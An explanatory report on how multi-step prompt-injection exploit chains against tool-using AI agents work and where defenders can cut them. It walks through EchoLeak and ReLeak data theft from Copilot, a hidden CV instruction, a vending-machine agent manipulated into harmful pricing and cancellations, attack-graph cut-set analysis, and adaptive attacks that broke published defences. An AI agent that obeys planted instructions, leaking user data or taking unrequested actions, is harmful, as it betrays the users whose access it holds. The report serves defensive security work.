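# Breaking multi-step exploit chains in tool-using AI agents

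## How an exploit chain through an AI agent works

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks. It reads material such as emails, files and web pages, and acts through software tools. A stranger who writes instructions into an email may get the agent to follow them, using the access its owner gave it. Getting from the email to stolen data or a harmful action usually takes several steps, each depending on the one before. This sequence is an exploit chain, and each step is a link.

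Later links depend on earlier ones, so a defender who reliably breaks one link stops every chain that runs through it. Security engineers disagree about which link to break and whether any single break is reliable enough.

### The agent loop

An AI agent is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces more text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The text it takes in on a given turn is its context. Ordinary software, here called the agent software, assembles the context, passes it to the model and reads the output. The developer gives the model a list of tools, and the model can respond with a tool call, a request to do something such as read a file or send a message, which software outside the model carries out.

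Suppose an employee asks an agent to find a supplier's delivery date and add it to the calendar. The agent software sends the model the developer's standing instructions, the employee's request and the list of tools. The model returns a tool call to search the mailbox. The software runs the search with the employee's permissions and adds the messages it finds to the context. The model reads them and returns another tool call to create a calendar entry, which the software runs. The loop ends when the model returns an answer instead of a tool call, and an application such as a mail client or a browser page displays that answer.

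That display step is called rendering. If the answer contains the address of an image, the application may contact the server at that address to fetch the image during rendering.

Some assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the user's mail and files for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the context before the model writes anything. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office programs, works this way. Other agents get their material through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Microsoft's *Protecting against indirect prompt injection attacks in MCP* (2025) describes as an open, standard interface between models and outside data and tools. MCP lets a user connect tools from many suppliers to one model.

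In all these designs the model only writes text. Ordinary software opens the files, sends the messages and loads the images, so a defender can stop an attack at points outside the model.

### Why a model may follow a stranger's instructions

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent follows them. The person typing to the model is the victim, whereas in direct prompt injection that person is the attacker. The attacker in the indirect form may have no access to the agent. Microsoft (2025), in an account of its own defences, lists emails, shared documents, web pages and tool call results as possible carriers, along with images and audio where a model accepts them. The instructions can be plain text, so the attack needs no special file format.

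The agent software may track which passage came from the user and which from an unknown sender, but it joins them into a single sequence of tokens, which the same layers of the network then process. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) points out that nothing in the architecture isolates instructions from data.

In SQL injection, an old attack on websites, someone types database commands into a form that expects a name or a search term. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never treats the visitor's input as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no such separation between instructions and input, because a model only predicts the next token from the text so far. One of the article's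 examples is a recruiting tool that asks a model whether a CV meets the requirements for a job. If the candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, the model receives both the employer's instructions and the candidate's as English text, and only their content and position distinguish them.

David C therefore prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a component that someone with fewer privileges can trick into misusing its privileges. David C doubts that this weakness can be fixed in a model, as it can in a classical confused deputy.

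Developers can help a model distinguish its instructions from outside text by putting delimiters around that text, labeling its source, warning the model about it, or training the model to rank some instructions above others. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats delimiters, labels and warnings as useful practice that still creates no hard security boundary. A well-trained model may ignore nearly every injected instruction, but its output varies from run to run and an attacker can rephrase and try again, so a low success rate doesn't guarantee that every attack will fail.

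*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes between an injection being present and an attack succeeding. An email containing instructions does no harm just by being in the context. Microsoft likewise treats an injection as a vulnerability only when it affects security, such as by leaking data or causing an action the user did not intend.

### The four links

**Injection** requires only a way to put text where the agent will read it and wording that the model will follow. For an email assistant, the victim's address is enough to deliver the text. The agent software can block the injection by keeping the text out of the context, using either a rule about senders or a classifier (a separate model trained to recognise injected instructions). If the text gets through, the model can still disregard it.

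Once the instruction is in, the attacker needs the agent to act on it through a **tool call**. The call can do whatever the agent's permissions allow, and these are often the user's own permissions. The model might not write the request, but if it does, the agent software can check it against a rule or ask the user to approve it before carrying it out. The service that holds the data can also reject requests that exceed the user's permissions, though this does little when the agent uses the user's credentials to request data the user is allowed to see.

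**Rendering** the answer can leak stolen data if the answer contains it, typically in the URL of an image or link. An application that loads images automatically sends the data out as soon as it displays the answer, whereas a link sends it only if the user clicks. The display component can block this step by removing external images and links or showing them as plain text.

**Outbound data flow** covers any route by which data leaves the system for a place an outsider can read. These routes include image requests, clicked links, and tools that send messages or write to a public code repository. Microsoft's list also includes covert channels, where an outsider learns something just by observing whether a tool ran. The attacker needs only one open route. A network firewall or browser policy can enforce an allowlist, which blocks requests to any destination not on the list.

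A single step can serve as more than one link in the chain. When an agent emails a file to a stranger, the tool call also creates the outbound flow, with no rendering involved. Similarly, rendering an image that loads automatically creates an outbound flow.

The links differ more sharply in the kind of defence available at each. Microsoft separates probabilistic defences, which lower the chance of an attack, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails however the model behaves. Model training and classifiers are probabilistic, while an allowlist in ordinary software is deterministic. Microsoft prefers deterministic controls where they are possible, but concedes that deterministic detection of injections remains an open research problem. A deterministic guarantee also covers only what its rule covers. An allowlist, for example, blocks every destination that is not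 on it but does not control what a permitted destination does with the data.

### EchoLeak

That limit played a part in EchoLeak, the best-known chain of this kind. The security company Aim Security disclosed this flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot (CVE-2025-32711) on 11 June 2025. Aim rated its severity 9.3, or critical, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. The attacker needed only to be able to email an employee, without malware or an account with the victim's organisation.

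*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the chain using the public disclosures. The email contained instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot's retrieval step brought the email into the context along with internal material the employee was allowed to see. The model followed the email's instructions and wrote sensitive details from the context into a web address in its answer. The application displaying the answer then tried to load that address as an image. The request went to a Microsoft domain that the application's policy permitted, and a service there forwarded the request, including the sensitive details, to the attacker's server.

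Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The victim did have to use Copilot, but an employee with access to it would presumably do so eventually. The attack also needed no unusual tool call. Copilot's normal retrieval served the same purpose as a file-reading tool in another agent, and it stayed within the employee's permissions throughout.

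Microsoft had put defences at several points on this path:

- a classifier for what Microsoft calls cross-prompt injection attempts, which should have caught the email on its way in;
- a filter that removes outside links from Copilot's answers before the user sees them;
- a content security policy, which is a list of the domains from which a page may load images and other resources.

All of these defenses failed against the same email. The classifier let the instructions in, the link filter left the address in the answer, and the policy allowed a domain that relayed the request. Because the policy failed, the attack worked without the employee clicking a link. Reddy and Gujral note that the first two failures were enough for a weaker version that required a click.

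They worked entirely from public material, did not reproduce the attack, and could not inspect Microsoft's filters, so the order of events is better established than the reasons each filter failed.

Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss said that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. Microsoft completed the fix that month, according to Reddy and Gujral's timeline. It made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Copilot now strips certain links and embedded images from outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to exclude outside communications from some of Copilot's answers. Microsoft said that the flaw had affected no customers, and nobody has reported an attacker using it.

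EchoLeak was new because it could take data from a widely used workplace product without the user clicking anything, and it got past several working defences. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system. That description is generous, because researchers built EchoLeak and others had already demonstrated data theft by injection against ChatGPT, Google Bard and Slack in 2023 and 2024.

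Researchers found more chains in Copilot after that fix. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December 2026, describes three, all zero-click. Simonovich works at Cato AI Labs, where the team behind EchoLeak now works too. Each chain again starts with an email that the victim need not open, but the data leaves by a different route. *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which relays a report by BleepingComputer, lists the routes as an image address, a link to a saved file, and code that Copilot ran in a sandbox (an isolated environment) whose documented block on outbound traffic did not hold. Microsoft patched the three chains between 17 September and 15 November 2026, and Cato knows of no use by attackers. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the researchers' verdict that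 "too little progress has been made". Cato sells AI security products, so it has an interest in that verdict. Whatever its opinion, an email could still get instructions into Copilot eighteen months after EchoLeak, and data could still get out by more than one route.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together leave an agent open to this kind of theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. EchoLeak exploited all three in Copilot, which could read the employee's files, took in email from anyone, and gave answers that could make an application contact an outside server.

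The trifecta describes the state of a system before an attack goes through the four links. Untrusted content makes injection possible. A tool call or a retrieval step can bring private data into the context. External communication includes rendering and every other outbound route, and Willison defines it broadly enough to include a link that a user might click. Removing any one of the three makes this kind of theft impossible, so each is a small cut set, the attack-graph term for a set of steps whose removal blocks every path to the goal.

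Removing one of the three capabilities is hard because users want all of them. An email assistant needs to read private mail, and one that read only trusted mail would miss most of the inbox. The combination can also arise without anyone choosing it. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP server, a single connector that could read public issues written by anyone, read private repositories, and publish changes where outsiders could see them. When users combine tools from several suppliers, no supplier is in a position to fix the vulnerability. In the cases Willison had collected, vendors usually responded by blocking the route by which data could leave, and the model remained as likely to follow injected instructions as before.

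The trifecta covers only data theft, but a chain can also end in a harmful change without any data leaving the system. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that sends phishing links to the user's colleagues from the user's own account, so the messages pass the standard checks against forged senders. Another example is an agent that runs an attacker's commands with the user's privileges. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), which models such attacks as malware with seven stages, includes unauthorised transactions among the possible endings. To cause a harmful change, an attacker needs only untrusted content and a tool that can change something, with or without access to private data. Even a perfect block on outbound data would not stop an agent from deleting a folder.

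### One strong control or several

Reddy and Gujral conclude from EchoLeak that no single measure suffices and that only defence in depth can contain such attacks. This means placing several defences so that one can fail without the attack succeeding. But EchoLeak can also support the opposite lesson, because Copilot already had layered defences and one email passed through all of them. Reddy and Gujral's own table of countermeasures, which is theoretical, lists a strict content security policy as enough to stop the zero-click theft by itself. On that reading, Copilot had enough defences, but its content security policy had a gap.

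Others disagree along similar lines. Microsoft advises developers to assume that injection is inevitable and to combine sanitised prompts, isolated content, monitoring and enforced policy. David C would rely more on deterministic safeguards that limit what the system can do, and less on keeping malicious text away from the model. Willison distrusts products marketed as catching 95% of attacks, a rate that is inadequate in web security, and tells users to avoid the trifecta altogether. Gruss places the flaw at the entry point, where agents mix trusted and untrusted data in one "thought process". He thinks the lasting fix is to redesign the models, or the applications built on them, to separate the two.

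Hardly anyone in this debate proposes relying on a single defence. The disagreement is about which control must hold when the others fail, and whether defenders should build it at the injection, the tool call, the rendering or the outbound flow.

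## How attack graphs show where a chain can be cut

Security engineers were working out where to break multi-step attacks long before AI agents existed. They draw an attack graph, which shows every known route to the attacker's goal, and look for steps that the routes share. Developers of AI agents can use the same method to calculate which step to block rather than argue about it, but the result is only as good as the graph and the estimated cost of blocking each step.

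### Attack trees

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) describes a simple kind of attack graph. The attacker's goal is at the top of the tree, and the branches below are ways of reaching it. In Schneier's example, a burglar who wants to open a safe can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange a faulty installation that makes it easy to open later. Any one of these is enough, so the goal is an OR node. Learning the combination by eavesdropping is an AND node, because the burglar must both listen to the owner's conversation and get the owner to say the combination.

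A defender can defeat an AND node by breaking any one of its parts, but must close every alternative to defeat an OR node. An exploit chain is an AND of its links. An agent with several inputs and exits has many such chains, joined by OR, so a control that breaks one may leave the others open.

An analyst can also write the attacker's cost beside each step. An OR node then costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs the sum of its parts. In Schneier's illustrative figures, the cheapest way into the safe without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. Paying that person better might raise the bribe to $80,000, but the cheapest attack would then cost $60,000, the price of hiring thugs to make threats. The next cheapest route limits what any single fix can achieve. Schneier thought that people who worried about key lengths in PGP, an email encryption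 program, overlooked this. He compared a longer key to "putting an enormous stake into the ground" and hoping the enemy would run into it, because an attacker could install a keystroke logger and ignore the encryption.

### Attack graphs and cut sets

*Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing, 2002) describes graphs in which each node is a state of the system and each arrow is a step the attacker can take. Each step has preconditions, which must hold before the attacker can take it, and effects, which change the state. For example, one step might create a trust relationship between two machines that a later step needs in order to log in. Similarly, prompt injection makes an agent's model follow the attacker's instructions, which is a precondition for the harmful tool call.

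Security teams used to draw these graphs by hand, which becomes impractical beyond about a hundred nodes, according to *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs*. Jha, Sheyner and Wing generated theirs with a model checker, a program that explores the states a model can reach and looks for violations of a rule. Their rule was that the intruder never gains control of a particular machine, so every violation was an attack. Their first network had two target machines and four kinds of attack. After they added two machines, four kinds of attack, and more vulnerabilities and firewall settings, the graph had 5,948 nodes and 68,364 arrows.

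A path is a sequence of steps from the starting state to the attacker's goal. A cut set, which Jha, Sheyner and Wing call a critical set, includes at least one step from every path. In the two-machine network, the intruder needed three of the four kinds of attack, so removing any one of those three would have protected the database server.

Finding the best set of fixes is harder than testing a proposed set. To test a set, the analyst deletes the steps it prevents and checks whether the goal is still reachable, which takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

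### The cheapest cut

The cheapest sufficient set of controls may not be the smallest. Suppose each control $a$ has a cost $c(a)$, and let $K(P)$ be the controls that break at least one step on path $P$. The defender wants the set $S$ that solves

$$\min_{S}\ \sum_{a\in S} c(a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad S\cap K(P)\neq\emptyset\ \text{ for every path } P.$$

The defender picks the set of controls with the lowest total cost that places at least one control on every path. This is the cost to the defender, unlike Schneier's dollar figures, which were costs to the attacker. It can include money and staff time, but for an agent much of it is lost usefulness.

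Jha, Sheyner and Wing minimised the number of fixes. *Cost Minimization of the Attack Graph for Thwarting Network Attacks* extends their problem by giving each fix a cost and solves it with integer programming, a standard method for yes-or-no choices under constraints. In *Efficient Minimum-Cost Network Hardening via Exploit Dependency Graphs*, Noel, Jajodia and colleagues expressed the fixes as changes to the network's initial conditions, such as which services are running, because those are what an administrator can change.

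With a handful of controls, a computer can try every combination. Eight controls allow 256 combinations, but each additional control doubles the number, and 60 controls allow more than a billion billion. Jha and colleagues showed that finding the smallest set that blocks every route is equivalent to the minimum hitting set problem. That problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. They proposed a greedy algorithm that repeatedly removes whichever kind of attack appears in the most remaining routes. The set it finds may be larger than necessary, but only by a bounded factor. If the most common kind of attack appears in 1,000 distinct routes, the set is at most about 7.5 times the smallest possible size.

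Choosing which controls to apply is hard largely because one control can break several steps at once. If each control removed a single arrow, this would be the minimum-cut problem, which standard algorithms solve quickly even on large graphs. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) proves that a similar problem for groups of cooperating agents is NP-hard when one control, such as revoking a shared credential, removes arrows in several places. A fast algorithm can solve it in one run when the controls at each point nest inside one another, as when pausing a task also stops everything the task would send.

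The costs of fixes can also overlap. Albanese, Jajodia and Noel (2012), in *Time-efficient and cost-effective network hardening using attack graphs*, point out that patching many systems may cost nearly the same as patching one. Adding up the separate costs then overstates the total, and the calculation can miss the best option unless someone lists the shared fix as a separate control.

### An invented example

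This example uses an invented agent that takes in untrusted text from email and web pages and can read the user's private files. Data can leave through three exits: external images and links in its rendered answers, web requests, and outgoing messages. The figures below for lost usefulness are also invented and use an arbitrary scale.

Blocking either source has a weight of 30, because reading email and web pages is much of the agent's job. Blocking reads of private data has a weight of 50. Among the exits, the weight is 2 for blocking external rendering, 10 for web requests and 15 for outgoing messages.

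To steal data, an attacker needs one of the two sources, private reading and one of the three exits, which makes six paths. To close all six, the defender must block both sources (60), private reading (50) or all three exits (27). Against theft alone, blocking the exits has the lowest total.

Suppose the agent can also edit files, and a harmful change to one is enough for the attacker. This attack needs only a source and the editing tool. It doesn't require reading private data or using an exit, so the exit controls don't prevent it. A gate on file changes adds 12, bringing the total to 39.

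A single policy gate over all tool calls costs 20. It lets the agent read private data, which the user's work depends on, but blocks web requests, messages and file changes that the policy doesn't allow. Separate controls on those three would cost 37. Rendering is not a tool call, so the defender still needs the rendering control. The gate and the rendering control together cut off both goals at a total cost of 22.

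| Controls | Cost | Stops theft | Stops file change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sources | 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Private reading | 50 | Yes | No |
| All three exits | 27 | Yes | No |
| Private reading and file gate | 62 | Yes | Yes |
| All three exits and file gate | 39 | Yes | Yes |
| Policy gate and rendering control | 22 | Yes | Yes |

The ranking depends on the controls' prices. The policy gate and rendering control together cost less than the separate controls only if the gate costs less than 37, and blocking both sources would be cheapest if each cost less than 11. But prices don't affect which controls are sufficient, and the exit controls can't prevent the file change whatever they cost.

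### What the calculation leaves out

Airlock makes a rough estimate of how much legitimate work each control would interrupt, and Zhan and colleagues note that safety never depends on this estimate. A bad estimate leads the defender to choose a cut that interrupts more work than necessary but still works. A path missing from the graph does more harm because the chosen cut may not stop the attack.

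Schneier warned that "there's always the chance that you forgot about an attack" and advised passing the tree to someone else, possibly over several months. Automation only partly helps, because a model checker finds every attack in the model it is given but none outside it. Suppose the invented agent also runs code in a sandbox that can unexpectedly reach the internet, as happened in one of the ReLeak chains against Copilot. Data could leave that way despite the policy gate and the rendering control, but blocking the agent from reading private data would still prevent the theft. An attack through an overlooked source, such as calendar invitations, would bypass a block on email and web pages, but the exit controls would still apply. A defender who may have missed an exit therefore has reason to accept more drawbacks for a cut nearer the entry, while one who may have missed a source has reason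 to do so for a cut nearer the exit.

The formula also treats a control as either present or absent, but a control that is present can still fail. EchoLeak got past a content security policy that was well placed on the graph, because the policy allowed a domain that relayed the data. Similarly, if a classifier misses 5% of malicious emails and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 50 has about a 92% chance of getting at least one through. A minimum-cost cut includes no backup for such failures, because a redundant control would only add to the total cost.

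Jha and colleagues accounted for uncertainty by assigning probabilities to some of the arrows and computing the intruder's chance of success. Their method works when only some of the probabilities are available, and they acknowledged that data on new vulnerabilities might not exist. For agents, a success rate measured against one set of attacks also may not hold for the next.

Adaptive attackers can exploit both gaps. They can reword an injection until it gets past a classifier, or look for an exit missing from the graph. Switching to another path in the graph doesn't help them, because a cut set includes a step on every path. Airlock's threat model excludes attackers who adapt to evade its monitoring, so its guarantees don't cover them.

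### Attack graphs for AI agents

*ATAG* (2025) adapts an existing tool to agents. The tool, MulVAL, derives attack graphs from logical rules about how an attacker can move through a network, and *ATAG* adds rules for AI-agent applications. Other work starts from the attacks themselves. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of agentic attack surfaces written with Sajad Homayoun, sorts most observed exploits into five reference paths:

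- a user's own prompt leads the model to misuse a tool;
- instructions hidden in outside content lead the model to misuse a tool;
- the attacker uses one tool to prepare an attack through another;
- the attacker plants text in a document index, and it affects the answers to later questions;
- a compromised agent passes malicious instructions to other agents.

A gate on tool calls sits on the paths that start from a user's prompt or hidden content, and on the path from one tool to another. Each step in a tool-to-tool chain can look harmless by itself, so a gate that judges each call separately may approve them all. Stopping attacks that spread between agents requires a gate on every agent. Index poisoning can cause harm through an answer that is false or leaks data, with no harmful tool call for a gate to catch. Cutting all five paths therefore requires something besides the gate, much as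 the invented agent needed its rendering control.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun also propose measuring privilege-escalation distance, the number of steps on the shortest path from an untrusted input to a privileged action. They take a longer distance to mean more barriers. The distance is a weaker guide than a cut set because it counts every step, whether or not anything there would stop an attacker. In the invented example, closing two of the three exits does not change the length of the shortest route to theft.

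Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, fully works out the cut sets for one scenario. Many agents carry the same dormant malicious rule, and a later message activates it, causing them to destroy data across an organisation. The attack requires six conditions: the rule is present, it survives until needed, something triggers it, the agent has authority to act, a valuable target is within its reach, and recovery fails. The attacker must also reach enough agents, for which Matsuoka gives three routes. The rule can arrive inside a model or add-on that many people install, it can enter the agents' shared memory after release, or infected agents can pass the attack to one another. The first two routes also need a trigger message that reaches the whole group.

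Every route needs all six conditions, so each condition is a cut set by itself. For example, a reliable authorization gate outside the model cuts every route by removing the agent's authority to act. Controls on reach work only in combination. The defender can block both the trigger messages and agent-to-agent spread, since blocking the messages alone leaves the spread open. Alternatively, the defender can check releases, restrict writes to shared memory and block agent-to-agent spread, but must do all three.

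Matsuoka adds that "not every mathematical cut is equally enforceable". To remove the rule or its trigger, a defender must recognise malicious meaning in text or know where all the text came from, and either effort may be incomplete. Ordinary software can deny an action or protect a backup. The gate that denies actions must work independently of the model and cover every action, so a list of permissions that the model interprets doesn't qualify. Protected backups cut only the organisation-wide outcome, since they don't prevent the first deletion. Matsuoka found no public record, up to 5 August 2026, of an attack that completed the whole scenario. Researchers have demonstrated the separate steps, but Matsuoka does not treat those demonstrations as evidence that anyone has carried out the full chain.

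*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that computes cuts while the agent runs, just before each tool call executes. It builds a graph of data provenance, meaning where each part of the call came from, and looks for the minimum cut between untrusted or secret sources and an unsafe effect. The system can't change calls that have already run, so it treats their arrows as impossible to cut. It can only block the current call or remove every argument that traces back to one of those sources.

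PACE can rarely remove an argument from a call, because the replacement must reveal nothing about the original, including its length, and the call must be one that would have happened whatever the argument said. The second condition usually cannot be guaranteed when a model chose the call, so in practice PACE blocks the call. On one benchmark, it proposed a cut for 5,842 of 6,647 recorded calls and never carried out a rewrite. Li and colleagues conclude that an optimal cut is not necessarily useful.

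Li and colleagues tested the cut on a set of cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines ordinary agent tasks with planted attacks. The cut alone reduced attack success from 37.4% to zero, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed from 76.8% to 13.6%. A separate check, which compared each call's effects with what the user's request authorised, also brought attack success to zero, while the agent still completed 64.6% of tasks. The version of PACE that they tested in full can restore a call that the cut would have blocked if the authorisation check approves it, but the mathematical guarantee of separation no longer covers that call. The graph also misses some paths, including external requests made inside a tool and secrets that the model has paraphrased.

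Airlock has more options because it acts across several agents and can pause a task, revoke one permission or hold one message. Zhan and colleagues tested it in a smart home where a corrupted calendar entry had misled the planning agent. After the alert, quarantining every affected agent stopped all the wrong device commands, and so did a minimum cut, which withdrew only the permissions for protected actions. The user's assistant answered none of its six questions under quarantine, but answered five correctly under the minimum cut. Airlock acts only after an alert. It raises one itself when an agent exceeds its permissions or resource limits, but it relies on outside detectors to notice corrupted content. It also counts a control as effective only if the order can arrive before the harmful action. In the tests, an order to the busiest site sometimes took more than two seconds.

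## The case for stopping injected instructions at the entry

Every chain that begins with a planted instruction depends on the model following it. If the model ignores the instruction and continues with the user's task, the later steps never happen, however many tools or ways to send data out the agent has. In attack-graph terms, following the instruction is a cut set by itself because it is a step on every such path.

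Stopping injected instructions at the entry could also take very little away from the user. For the invented agent in the previous section, blocking both sources carried a penalty of 60 because the user lost email and web pages. A model that read both but reliably ignored any commands planted in them would close the same paths to theft and file changes, and the user would lose almost nothing. The argument depends on how reliably a model can ignore those commands.

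A defence at the entry also covers harms that nobody thought to list. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an AI model of the same name that the company trained to find injections. In one test, the model attacked an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. Pricing and ordering are part of the agent's job, and $0.50 was the lowest price allowed. A developer could write a rule against each of these actions only after thinking of it.

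Sometimes the later controls have nothing to block. In David C's recruiting example, the hidden line in the CV causes harm through the tool's answer. The tool makes no forbidden call and sends no data out, so the only place to stop the attack is where the model reads the CV.

The model is also the one component that many products share, so the company that trains it can make every agent built on it harder to hijack.

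### Ranking, marking and screening

Instruction-priority training teaches a model to rank instructions by source. The developer's standing instructions come first and the user's come second, while text that arrives through a tool has no authority of its own. Training uses examples in which these sources conflict and rewards the model for following the higher-ranked one. The method requires no changes to the agent software, but only someone who can train the model can use it.

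OpenAI trained an attacker model, GPT-Red, through self-play against a varied group of defender models that trained at the same time. GPT-Red earned a reward for each successful injection, and the defenders earned rewards for resisting injections while still completing their original tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. Each practice scenario specified what the attacker controlled, such as part of a file, a banner on a web page or the body of an email. OpenAI then used the finished attacker to generate injections to train GPT-5.6, which it released in 2026.

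Rewarding the defenders for finishing their tasks matters because a model can become hard to hijack by refusing to do much. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 kept its normal abilities, and tested it for needless refusals with tasks designed to provoke them. If that holds in ordinary use, the method reduces an agent's usefulness far less than some controls later in the chain, such as the provenance cut in PACE.

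Ranking instructions by source can't settle every case. A user who asks an agent to follow the setup guide in a code repository wants it to obey text that a stranger wrote, so the model has to judge whether an instruction stays within what the user asked for. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts planted instructions as an attack when they are meant to redirect an agent beyond the user's request. Nobody has reduced that judgement to a rule that ordinary software could apply, so this defence remains probabilistic.

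Marking happens earlier, when the agent software assembles the context. Spotlighting separates trusted and untrusted text with delimiter tokens and adds instructions for how the model should treat each. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the request comes last in the context. Developers can use either technique with a model they did not train, and each adds only a few tokens. But marking changes only the model's input, so the model may still give too much weight to the wrong passage.

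A classifier screens incoming content before the agent's model reads it, and the agent software then either withholds flagged content or stops the task. Most of these classifiers are small models trained on a mixture of harmless text and known attacks, and a company can replace one without changing the main model. But a classifier often judges a passage out of context. An instruction to delete a file might be an attack in one conversation and routine office work in another, so a stricter classifier also blocks more legitimate text.

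### Twelve defences against an adaptive attacker

Developers often test such defences on a fixed collection of known injections. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argued that developers learn little from these tests, because real attackers adapt to the defence they see. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tailored attacks to each of twelve published defences, using gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, automated search, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. Developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

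The marking techniques, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, did badly. On AgentDojo, the benchmark that Li and colleagues also used, the search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both, while the benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. Human competitors produced 265 working attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching.

Training on a fixed set of attacks did no better. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, and the search raised it to 96%. Another trained defence, StruQ, failed in every case Nasr and colleagues tried. The model had learned to rank passages by their source, and many of the successful attacks misled it about that source.

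The search beat three of four classifiers more than 90% of the time, including Google's Model Armor, which the team tested with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It beat the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time.

Two further defences relied on a hidden check. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one. If the same tool calls appear, the outside text must have caused them. This method doesn't depend on recognising malicious wording, but the search still succeeded 76% of the time without knowing how MELON worked, and 95% of the time with that knowledge. Data Sentinel, which gives a model a small secret task and checks whether the outside text disrupts it, failed in every case.

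(The two remaining defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly target jailbreaks, in which the user is the one trying to get past the model's rules. They failed at similar rates.)

These percentages describe an attacker who can search at length before the result counts, so they are not the odds that any one malicious email will work. The attacker also had advantages that a real attacker might lack. When attacking classifiers, the search could see the detector's confidence score after each try. Nasr and colleagues also assumed a large computing budget, to test whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much effort it took. But the human competitors had only limited feedback, and together they succeeded in every scenario in a selected subset, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. Combining several guardrails didn't stop the attacks.

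In earlier research on image classifiers, training against a fixed set of attacks failed in the same way, but training that kept generating new attacks against the current model gave meaningful protection. Nasr and colleagues conclude that only the second kind of training has a record of working. GPT-Red's self-play is of that kind, and OpenAI published it nine months after the failures of October 2025, so those failures don't show that it fails too.

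### How well recent models resist

AI companies publish the results of prompt-injection tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat and The Decoder have reported figures from Anthropic's cards, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers an August 2026 update to one of OpenAI's. Some results are success rates for a single attempt, while others give the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds, which is at least as high. In the table below, "mixed" means a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan that covers coding, tool use and computer use.

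| Model | Task | Attempts | Attack success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with safeguards | Computer use | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browsing | 1 | 31.5% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with safeguards | Browsing | 1 | 0.5% | VentureBeat |
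| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect tests | 1 | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's indirect tests | 1 | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mixed | 15 | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra with safeguards | Mixed | 15 | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mixed | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Mixed | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |

How well an agent resists injected instructions depends heavily on its task. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but more than one in six attempts succeeded when it operated a computer through its graphical interface. An agent that does both jobs is as vulnerable as it is in the less secure one, because the attacker chooses where to plant the text.

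Browsing was also a weak spot until recently. In May 2026, Opus 4.8 without safeguards followed nearly a third of the injections in Anthropic's browser test. Anthropic's external safeguards cut that to 0.5%, so a developer who used the model without them would have had a much less secure agent. Opus 5, a later model, had an attack success rate of 0% across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. That result is still statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 2.3% in similar scenarios.

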